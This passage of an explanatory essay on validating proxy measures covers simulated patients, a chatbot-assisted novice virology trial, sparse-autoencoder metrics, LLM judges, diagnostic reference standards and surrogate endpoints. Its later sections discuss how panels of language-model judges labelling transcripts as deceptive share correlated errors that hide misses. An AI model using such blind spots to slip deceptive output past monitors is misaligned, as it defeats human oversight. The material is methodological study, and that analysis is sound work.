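One of those added tests used language models to play the patients, which would be much cheaper than a trial. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their average scores only weakly predicted whether real people chose the right action, and didn't predict whether they named a relevant condition.

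The trial's own criterion is still only an indirect measure of health. The participants weren't ill, and they might have behaved differently if they had been frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether newer models' higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

Leading models outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has raised fears that chatbots could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory, using tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

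The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading chatbots with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome, which they had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Two couriers collected and mixed the two groups' samples so that the staff who tested them couldn't tell who had used a chatbot.

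Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

The researchers then pooled the evidence from all five of the trial's tasks, which include pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the registered one. But the chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

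This null result has several possible explanations, only one of which is that biology benchmarks don't predict how much a model helps novices.

The trial had low statistical power because the tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If they had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial therefore makes a huge effect unlikely but can't rule out a doubling of the odds.

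Experts wrote the benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten people in the chatbot group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The benchmarks should have accounted for clumsy use if their target is how much chatbots help ordinary beginners. But if the target is what a determined group could do after months of practice, the trial studied the wrong people.

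The trial counted people as successful only if they finished all three tasks, so someone who got most of the way counted the same as someone who never started. More than nine in ten people failed in both groups, so the outcome hardly varied and there was little for any proxy to predict. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone with harmful aims would have to do.

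Some evidence suggests that the problem lies in the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on tests of laboratory protocols, virology and DNA assembly, but in the DNA task the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Because every model in the trial had high scores, the trial can't show whether models with higher scores help more. Testing this would require at least one more group, using a model with much lower scores. If that group did as well as the one with the best models, it would be strong evidence that the benchmarks don't predict how much a model helps. The results apply to mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst that newer models could do.

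### Metrics for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face a harder version of the problem, because they often have to use one proxy as the criterion for another. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, which researchers hope will match meaningful concepts. In its basic form, training minimises this quantity:

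loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and h records how active each feature is. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Both terms are easy to measure, so most developers have judged new designs by how well they reconstruct the list at a given level of sparsity.

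An autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and sparsity even if its features mean nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, and researchers would learn nothing from it. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight metrics closer to what researchers want. One metric, RAVEL, tests whether editing features can change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. A design called Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics, but a developer who relied on reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected it because it was slightly worse than its rivals on both.

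That conclusion depends on whether the new metrics are valid. In *SAEBench*, "spurious correlation removal" and "targeted probe perturbation" both test whether deleting a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked both metrics on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so it could measure how closely the features learned by each of 35 autoencoders matched the true ones. At its usual setting, which deletes 10 features, the perturbation score correlated at −0.03 with that match. The removal score correlated at 0.65 with the match when it deleted 10 features and at −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with 10 deletions, it ranked an autoencoder built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

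Those two scores are among the five on which Matryoshka came top, so it now has three wins that count. One is on sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a handful of features. This metric did much better in Chanin's check, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the autoencoders could be expected to learn. The finding of Karvonen and colleagues therefore probably survives, with less support than it seemed to have. (The features of a real language model may also differ from the artificial ones.)

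Chanin's audit also contains an example of range restriction. The metrics' rankings correlated at 0.44 across four autoencoders with very different designs, but at only 0.08 across four versions of Matryoshka that differed in a single setting. Developers usually compare small variations of one design, where the metrics' rankings agree least.

A more practical test is whether people do a job better with a sparse autoencoder than without one. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of their tasks, and Chanin cites similar results from other groups. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers outperformed ones built on autoencoder features, even with scarce data or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered a model better than autoencoders did. An autoencoder can therefore beat all others on every metric and still be a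 poor choice for the job, and comparing autoencoders only with one another would not reveal this.

### Quality scores and sales

Many companies have a language model grade conversations on several qualities and then combine the grades into one score. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a score on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 60 conversations between human consultants and parents on seven qualities. Payment records showed that 25 of the parents had subscribed and 35 had not.

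| Grade | Rank correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the parent wants) | 0.368 |
| Pacing (judging when to press on and when to pause) | 0.354 |
| Contextual memory | 0.018 |
| Overall score | 0.272 |

The overall score did worse than the two best grades because it also included grades that predicted little. When Chen and colleagues gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, the correlation rose to 0.351, which was still no better than need elicitation alone. They chose those weights using the same 60 conversations, so part of the gain is probably luck, and they say the weights need testing on new data.

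The paper's conclusion that memory is irrelevant to sales goes further than the data support. With 60 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.27 for memory and from about 0.13 to 0.57 for need elicitation, so the two overlap. The range of memory scores may also be restricted. If nearly all human consultants remember what a parent has told them, memory varies too little to predict anything, but an AI agent that kept forgetting the child's age might well lose sales because of it.

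Contamination could partly explain why some grades predicted payment. If the transcripts included the moment when a parent agreed to buy, the judge may have rated the pacing as good because it saw the sale succeed. Hiding the end of each conversation from the judge would be a simple check.

An earlier pilot shows how much the choice of sample matters. In its 14 conversations, some by human consultants and some by an AI agent, higher scores went with fewer sales. None of the AI agent's conversations led to a sale, so the result mostly reflected the difference between the agent and the humans. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers studied human consultants alone.

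The larger study has its own sampling problem, since about 42% of its conversations ended in payment, compared with 0.5% of the 59,316 conversations in the platform's records. Oversampling sales is a sensible way to study a rare event, but it inflates the correlation. The same average difference in need elicitation between buyers and non-buyers would give a correlation of only about 0.05 across all the records.

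The effect on individual predictions is just as large. Suppose a cut-off on the score picks out 70% of the conversations that end in payment and 30% of those that don't. In the study's sample, 63% of the selected conversations would end in payment, but across the whole platform only about 1 in 80 would. A manager could use such a score to decide which conversations to read first, but not to forecast whether a particular parent will pay.

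## Working without a trustworthy reference standard

METR could ask maintainers whether they would accept a patch, and a matchmaking company can look up which parents paid. Doctors often have no comparable way to check a diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, note that most conditions have no single error-free test. The same problem arises when a person or a language model labels a transcript "deceptive", because usually no later event shows whether the label was right.

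When researchers cannot observe the true state of each case directly, they rely on a reference standard, the best available procedure for deciding it. Treating that standard as perfect distorts their results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The reference test has a sensitivity of 0.7, so it detects 140 of them, and a specificity of 0.9, so it wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients. A new test that never made a mistake would agree with only 140 of the reference's 220 positives, so researchers who trusted the reference would conclude that the new test misses 36% of cases. A test that made exactly the same mistakes as the reference would appear perfect. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) mentions a real instance in which a computer's diagnoses looked worse than they were because researchers took a physician's diagnoses as correct.

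### Expert panels

Because a single expert can be wrong, the obvious alternative is to ask several. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 diagnostic studies that used a panel, 30 of them in psychiatry. Of the 63 that reported the panel's size, 29 used two people and 18 used three. Only 29 of the 81 explained how the panel handled disagreements, and 67 left out key information about the method.

A panel's diagnosis is a contaminated criterion if the panel has seen the result of the test under study, but hiding that result may deprive the panel of useful information. In two of the studies, the panels therefore diagnosed each patient twice, first without the result and then with it.

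Experts who classify cases without seeing the proxy's result may still rely on the same assumptions as the proxy. *Reply to Schouten et al* discusses an earlier study by the same researchers, which compared an expert panel's classifications with the official criteria for nociplastic pain, a type of chronic pain that tissue or nerve damage doesn't explain. The reply concedes that the panel and the criteria draw on the same ideas about the condition, which may have inflated their agreement.

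Agreement within a panel is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compared language models with three senior specialists, who diagnosed each patient from the records without seeing the models' answers. The specialists' agreement had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers reasonably say this confirms that their standard is reliable, but it doesn't show that the diagnoses were right. If a record left out an important symptom, all three specialists could miss the same disease and still agree.

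### Composite reference standards

A composite reference standard replaces the panel's discussion with a fixed rule, such as "the patient has the disease if any of these tests is positive". Typhoid looks like a good candidate because extra tests might catch the cases that blood culture misses. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, blood culture has perfect specificity but a sensitivity of only about 50%.

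They will also add false positives. Suppose each extra test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, and that all the errors are independent. The number of patients out of 1,000 whom the "any positive" rule would misclassify is then:

| Tests in the composite | If 200 have typhoid | If 500 have typhoid |
|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 100 | 250 |
| Culture and one extra test | 110 | 125 |
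| Culture and two extra tests | 161 | 118 |

The composite helps where typhoid is common but does harm where it is rarer. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) makes the general points that adding tests can make a composite less accurate and that its results vary with how common the disease is, so estimates from different studies may not be comparable. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that the "any positive" rule is guaranteed to beat a single imperfect test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's.

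AI benchmarks also use composite reference standards, though rarely under that name. HELM Safety, for example, labels a response unsafe if either of its two judges gives it less than the top mark. This catches more unsafe responses than one judge would, but it also combines both judges' false alarms.

Some composites include the tests they are supposed to evaluate. *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis* compared three blood tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Its composite counted patients as infected if microscopy found the parasite or at least two of the three tests were positive. If two of the tests gave the same patient a false positive, both results would therefore count as correct. The researchers also ran a latent class analysis, which doesn't need such a rule.

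### Latent class analysis

In latent class analysis, researchers treat the truth as a latent variable with two values, such as "infected" and "not infected", and estimate each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement between the tests. Whether they can do this depends on the number of unknowns.

Two yes/no tests, A and B, sort patients into four groups: positive on both, on A only, on B only, and on neither. The four proportions add up to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the prevalence p (the share of patients who have the disease), the sensitivities s_A and s_B, and the specificities c_A and c_B. If the tests err independently, the proportion of patients who are positive on both is:

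P(both positive) = p × s_A × s_B + (1 − p) × (1 − c_A) × (1 − c_B)

Three such equations can't determine five unknowns, and infinitely many combinations fit the data equally well.

Hui and Walter's solution was to give both tests to a second population in which the disease is more or less common. That adds three more proportions but only one more unknown, the second prevalence, which makes six equations for six unknowns. A third test in a single population also works, with seven proportions for seven unknowns. The two-population version requires that:

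- each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations
- the prevalence differs between the populations
- among people with the same true state, an error on one test doesn't make an error on the other more or less likely. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

The researchers also have to assume that the tests are better than guessing, because the equations have a second solution in which the sick and healthy groups are switched.

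Hui and Walter tried the method on the standard Mantoux test for tuberculosis and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated the prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and the share of cases missed at 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by bacterial culture, Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

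Those figures are close, but the culture results came from the same sanatorium study, so the comparison is probably not independent. It also can't show how often false positives occur, since all 362 patients had tuberculosis. Hui and Walter thought it was reasonable to assume that tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, are independent, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests. Someone whose skin reacted to a related bacterium might well get a false positive on both.

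### When two tests make the same mistakes

The same 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, now take two tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. In one version, all the errors are independent. In the other, both tests wrongly flag the same 80 healthy people, while their misses remain independent.

| | Independent errors | Identical false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients positive on both tests | 98 | 98 |
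| Healthy patients positive on both tests | 8 | 80 |
| Patients on whom the tests agree | 772 (77%) | 916 (92%) |
| Double positives who are really ill | 92% | 55% |

When the tests' errors coincide, the tests agree more often, but a double positive is much weaker evidence of illness. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, since kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.76. In the second version, a positive result on one test is right 64% of the time (140 out of 220). Requiring a second positive removes 42 patients who are ill and none of the false alarms, so a double positive is right only 55% of the time (98 out of 178).

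Latent class analysis can overestimate the accuracy of tests that tend to make the same errors. Suppose two tests each have a false-positive rate of 10%, and both wrongly flag 4% of healthy people instead of the 1% expected from independent errors. If the tests are given to two large populations with prevalences of 20% and 50%, Hui and Walter's equations produce a false-positive rate of 5% for each test and prevalences of 26% and 54%. These wrong values fit the data perfectly because the model can match six proportions exactly with six unknowns, so no data are left to check the fit.

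### The dispute over latent class analysis

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, showed the same problem in real data. They ran the analysis on 666 sets of results from three hearing tests without using the true hearing status, which was known. The analysis estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when it was really 42%. It estimated the three false-positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%, when they were really 40%, 36% and 54%. For the 207 cases positive on all three tests, it estimated a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% were impaired.

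With three tests and seven unknowns, the test results can't show whether the errors are independent. Pepe and Janes could check only because they knew the truth, and they found that the errors were strongly related. They also objected that the analysis estimates how accurately tests detect a disease that nobody has clinically defined. They concluded that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". In the milder version they published in a journal, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they asked researchers to justify their assumptions from a clear definition of the disease and from the biology of the tests.

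The milder conclusion seems right. The hearing tests were poor, and the tuberculosis estimates looked accurate as far as anyone could check. But researchers who have only the test results can't tell which situation they are in.

Instead of assuming that the tests' errors are independent, an analysis can estimate how far they overlap. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for four tests of a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms that allowed those two tests' errors to be related. Each term adds an unknown, and Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer.

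More tests would supply more information, but perhaps not enough. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong kind of overlap biases the estimates, and that with few tests, statistical checks may not distinguish the wrong kind from the right one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of schistosomiasis studies, reports that telling them apart is typically very difficult even with ten tests, far more than most studies could use.

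Defenders of the method therefore bring in information from outside the test results. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* starts from existing evidence about the standard test's sensitivity and specificity, which leaves less for the new data to determine. The answer is only as reliable as that evidence. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that researchers should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which tests' errors are related.

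The most convincing remedy is to find out the truth for a few cases. In a follow-up study described by the US medical research agency NIH, Albert and Dodd found that the assumed type of overlap hardly affected the estimates when even a small percentage of cases had a definitive test. The two-test example shows why. A hospital that thoroughly investigated 50 randomly chosen double positives would expect to confirm about 46 if the errors were independent, but only about 28 if the false positives were identical. This remedy needs a definitive test, which doctors have for only some diseases.

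### Panels of language-model judges

Developers who want more trustworthy labels than one language model can provide often ask several and take a vote. Like experts on a panel, the models may share mistakes. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, argue that there is every reason to expect this. The leading models have similar designs, learn from much of the same text, and go through similar training on human preferences. Developers also train some models directly on the output of others.

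Dell and Rambachan cite evidence that different models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that leading models tend to fail on the same benchmark items, and that more capable models fail more similarly. Two other groups found strongly correlated errors across models and prompts in economics tasks. None of these studies directly tested judges labeling transcripts as deceptive, so the overlap there could be larger or smaller. But if Kim and colleagues' result carries over, replacing weak judges with strong ones would reduce the number of errors and make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing judges.

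Adding judges doesn't help much either. If k judges have equally large errors and each pair's errors correlate at r, averaging their scores reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2.

A developer could try to estimate the judges' error rates with Hui and Walter's method by having two judges label transcripts from two models, one of which deceives more often. Correlated errors would bias the estimates, as they do in medicine. Each judge would also have to be equally accurate on both models' transcripts, which fails if a judge favours text that resembles its own.

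Judges can also agree because they all rated the same flawed material. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, discusses tests in which AI agents serve simulated customers. Simulated customers are more polite than real ones and ask more questions, and an agent's success rate can vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulates the customer. Even perfect agreement among judges about these conversations doesn't show how well the agent would serve real customers.

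Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. To check this count, Caban had three language models from different companies classify the same papers, and their answers agreed closely with Caban's and with each other (0.834, where 1 is perfect). This is a reasonable use of a panel of models because anyone can check the answer in the paper. On the vaguer question of whether each paper had used a suitable measure, the four raters' estimates of the share with a problem ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban chose some of the papers because they illustrated known failures, so neither result describes the whole field.

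Dell and Rambachan suggest two better ways to use a panel. The first is to measure how much the models' errors overlap on tasks with known answers, then report a range. Suppose two judges have the same error rates as the two medical tests, 20% of transcripts are deceptive, and results on those tasks suggest that between 1% and 4% of honest transcripts are wrongly flagged by both judges. Then between 75% and 92% of the transcripts that both judges flag are deceptive. The second is to work out how much overlap would overturn a decision. If a decision requires at least 80% of those shared flags to be correct, it is overturned once both judges wrongly flag more than about 3% of honest transcripts.

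The other approach is to have people label a random sample of transcripts as carefully as possible and use those labels to correct the judges. Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred labels are often enough for a yes/no question if the model's labels are reasonably accurate. The labelers need a definition they can apply from the transcript alone. For example, a careful reader can check whether a model's reply contradicts a document it was given, but even the most careful labels would be fallible evidence of whether the model intended to mislead.

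### When raters disagree for good reasons

All of these methods treat disagreement as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, but careful readers can also disagree about what counts as deception. If a chatbot that sells insurance answers every question truthfully but never mentions an important exclusion, some careful readers will call that deceptive and others won't, because they disagree about whether silence can deceive.

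If 60% of careful readers would call a transcript deceptive and a developer asks three of them at random, the majority will say "not deceptive" about 35% of the time, although none of them has misread anything. A larger panel would give a more stable result, but this transcript would get the same label as one that 95% of readers call deceptive. Latent class analysis also assigns each case one true state, so people with a minority definition may appear to make more errors. Dell and Rambachan recommend treating raters as noisy measurements only if the concept is well defined. Otherwise, they suggest exploring the data for patterns that could help define it.

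*Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion* studied 61 dentists and dental students diagnosing erosive tooth wear. The share of positive diagnoses ranged from 12% for one rater to 90% for another. The researchers found clusters of raters who seemed to share an idea of what counts as tooth wear. In one cluster the raters' shares ranged from 65% to 82%, and in another from 43% to 51%. The members of a panel drawn from only one of these clusters would probably agree well, but the choice of cluster would largely determine how common tooth wear appeared to be.

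Researchers can distinguish careless labeling from differences in definition by having people label the same transcripts again a few weeks later. If people often contradict their own earlier labels, the labels are noisy. If they repeat their labels but still disagree with one another, they are probably using different definitions, and a written rule about whether omissions count should remove much of the disagreement.

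A developer should compare language-model judges with the full spread of human answers, not only with the majority. If five judges all call the insurance transcript honest but 60% of people call it deceptive, the judges probably define deception as the other 40% do. The developer could then report separate rates for false statements and misleading omissions, so that people who define deception differently can each find the figure they need.

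## Why changing a marker may not change the outcome

A criterion study with perfectly accurate labels can show that a marker (a proxy measured in the body) predicts an outcome, but not what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the marker. Grey hair predicts death fairly well, but no one expects dyeing it to extend life. With a blood test, it is easier to assume wrongly that changing the marker will change the outcome, because the marker usually has some plausible role in the disease.

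People who mistakenly assume that changing a marker will change the outcome are in effect multiplying two numbers. If a drug raises a marker by 1 unit, and patients whose marker is 1 unit higher have outcomes that are 0.5 better, the drug should apparently improve outcomes by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The first number comes from a randomised comparison, but the second usually comes from comparing patients who differ in many ways besides the marker.

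### Prentice's criteria

*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) credits the statistician Ross Prentice with the first formal attempt to define when a marker can stand in for an outcome. Under his 1989 definition, a marker is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The definition is specific to the treatments being compared, so a marker can be a surrogate in tests of one drug but not of another.

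Researchers usually check the definition through four criteria, which Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, set out in words. In symbols, Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and f(T | S) means the distribution of T among patients with a given value of S:

1. The treatment affects the marker: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S)
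2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T)
3. The marker predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T)
4. The whole effect on the outcome goes through the marker: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

The fourth is the strict condition that Schultzberg applied to offline evals. It means that among patients with the same marker value, knowing who took the drug doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. Prentice studied the time until an event, so he wrote it with the hazard λ_T(t), the rate at which patients who have had no event so far have one at time t:

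λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t))

For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, researchers can check the criteria with three regressions:

S = μ_S + αZ + error
T = μ_T + βZ + error
T = μ + β_S Z + γS + error

Here α is the treatment's effect on the marker and β is its total effect on the outcome. The slope γ is how much better the outcome is for each extra unit of the marker within each treatment group. The effect that remains after adjusting for the marker is β_S = β − αγ. The fourth criterion requires β_S to be zero.

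No trial can show that β_S is exactly zero, only that it isn't significantly different from zero, and that result is easiest to get in a small trial. If the estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5.

### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that researchers could report how much of the effect goes through the marker instead of asking whether all of it does:

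proportion explained = (β − β_S) / β

If the total treatment effect is 0.5 and 0.1 remains after adjusting for the marker, the marker explains 80% of the effect. This percentage is very unstable because calculating it means dividing by an uncertain estimate of the treatment effect.

Suppose the total effect is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. It is statistically significant (p is about 0.01), and its 95% interval is 0.11 to 0.89. Even if the researchers knew that the part of the effect going through the marker was exactly 0.4, the proportion explained could be anywhere from 45% to 370%. A standard error of 0.05 would narrow that range to between 67% and 100%, but few trials measure an effect that is ten times its standard error.

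A result of 370% also shows that this isn't really a proportion. It goes above 100% when the drug helps through the marker and does harm in some other way, and it can be negative. When a drug has no effect on the outcome, the denominator is zero and the calculation is meaningless.

### Passing all four criteria without causing anything

Trials randomise the drug but not the marker, so treated patients with high marker values may differ from those with low values in ways that also affect the outcome. If they do, adjusting for the marker brings back the kind of bias that randomisation was meant to remove.

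Suppose each patient has an unmeasured level of underlying health, h. The marker equals h, plus 1 if the patient takes the drug. The outcome equals 0.5 × h, plus 0.5 if the patient takes the drug, because the drug also opens the arteries. The marker has no effect on the outcome. But the outcome is half the marker in every patient, treated or not, so all four criteria hold and the proportion explained is 100%. A second drug that raised the marker by 1 and did nothing else would not improve the outcome.

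Weir and Taylor describe an alternative by Frangakis and Rubin, who looked at people whose marker would be the same with or without the treatment. If the marker is a good surrogate, the treatment should not affect the outcome in those people. This requirement is sensible, but nobody can observe the same patient with and without the treatment, so researchers have to make assumptions about who those people are. The requirement also wouldn't catch the problem in the example, because the drug changes everyone's marker, leaving nobody to check.

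Bujkiewicz and colleagues say that single-trial methods are not enough and validation needs several trials. In the example, a trial of a second drug with a different mechanism could have shown immediately that the marker was useless.

### The surrogate paradox

Sometimes a drug improves a marker that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes patients worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Tyler VanderWeele, in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), identified three ways it can happen.

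The simplest is a direct harmful effect. Suppose treatment raises the marker by 1, and each patient's benefit is 0.5 times the change in the marker, minus 0.8 for being treated at all:

net effect = 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3

The marker does help in this case, and a drug without the side effect would be worth having. Anyone who measured only the marker would expect a gain of 0.5. The proportion explained would be −167%, a sign that something is wrong, but computing it requires the outcome data that the marker was meant to replace.

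A shared cause of the marker and the outcome can produce the paradox without any side effect. Suppose again that the marker equals h, plus 1 for treated patients, but that the outcome is now 0.7 × h − 0.2 × marker, so the marker is slightly harmful. In each treatment group, a patient whose h is 1 unit higher has a marker 1 unit higher and an outcome 0.5 better (0.7 − 0.2), which makes the marker look beneficial. The drug raises the marker without changing h, so the outcome falls by 0.2. An AI safety score could mislead in a similar way if the developers who train hardest for it also monitor their users most closely, because the monitoring might be preventing the harm.

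In the last route, the drug raises the marker mainly in people whose outcomes depend little on it. Suppose a drug raises the marker by 1 in 80 of every 100 patients, and their outcomes improve by only 0.1 per unit. In the other 20, it lowers the marker by 1, and their outcomes worsen by 2 per unit. The marker rises by 0.6 on average, and raising it by 1 in everyone would improve the average outcome by 0.48. But the drug makes the average outcome 0.32 worse (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.32), because it lowers the marker in the patients whose outcomes depend on it most.

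Milder versions of all three can cancel a drug's benefit without causing net harm. In real trials it is often hard to tell which route was responsible.

### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

Heart attack survivors often have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, on the reasonable theory that a small disturbance in rhythm could trigger a fatal one.

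The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this theory unusually well. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so a failure to change the marker could not explain the result.

*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported on 1,498 patients who took one of those two drugs or a matching placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups.

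The usual explanation is that the drugs were directly harmful. Both slow electrical signals in the heart, which suppresses the extra beats but can set off a lethal rhythm where the muscle is scarred or short of blood. A common cause may also have played a part. If extra beats are mostly a sign of a badly damaged heart, suppressing them would have brought little benefit to offset the harm. CAST can't separate these explanations, but under either one, prescribing the drugs because they suppressed extra beats caused deaths.

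### Lowering lipoprotein(a)

The case for lowering Lp(a) was much stronger than the case for suppressing extra heartbeats. Ionis, which discovered pelacarsen, says that genes determine about 90% of a person's Lp(a) level and that diet and lifestyle have little effect on it. An unhealthy lifestyle is therefore unlikely to explain why people with high Lp(a) have more heart attacks.

Researchers can also use genes to do something close to an experiment, called Mendelian randomisation. They compare people who inherited variants that raise a marker with people who didn't. Parents pass on such variants roughly at random, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and a difference in heart disease suggests that the marker helps to cause it. According to Vidal's *Présentations au congrès de l'AHA d'études négatives*, Karol Watson, a cardiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told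 the American Heart Association's meeting in November 2026 that genetic, cohort, animal and laboratory studies all pointed to Lp(a) as a cause and not just a marker. Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic, who presented the pelacarsen trial, said success had been "uniformly expected", according to HeadTopics.

The Lp(a)HORIZON trial randomly assigned 8,322 people with cardiovascular disease and an Lp(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL to pelacarsen (4,157) or placebo (4,165). The drug sharply lowered Lp(a) but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Among patients who started with at least 90 mg/dL, 12.3% of each group had an event (HealthDay, 2026).

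Blaha had cited an estimate, based on two studies, that Lp(a) would have to fall by 66 to 90 mg/dL to reduce cardiovascular disease by about 20%. At 12 months, Lp(a) was 169 nmol/L lower with pelacarsen than with placebo, or about 68 mg/dL using the conversion in Blaha's slides (125 nmol/L equals 50 mg/dL). This conversion is approximate because Lp(a) particles vary in size. By that estimate, pelacarsen should have prevented roughly 15% to 20% of events. The overall event rates were 12.3% with pelacarsen and 12.1% with placebo, which imply a risk ratio of 1.02, with a 95% interval from about 0.91 to 1.14. The trial was large enough to detect the expected benefit, but its results make a reduction of more than about 9% unlikely.

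#### Explanations that are still open

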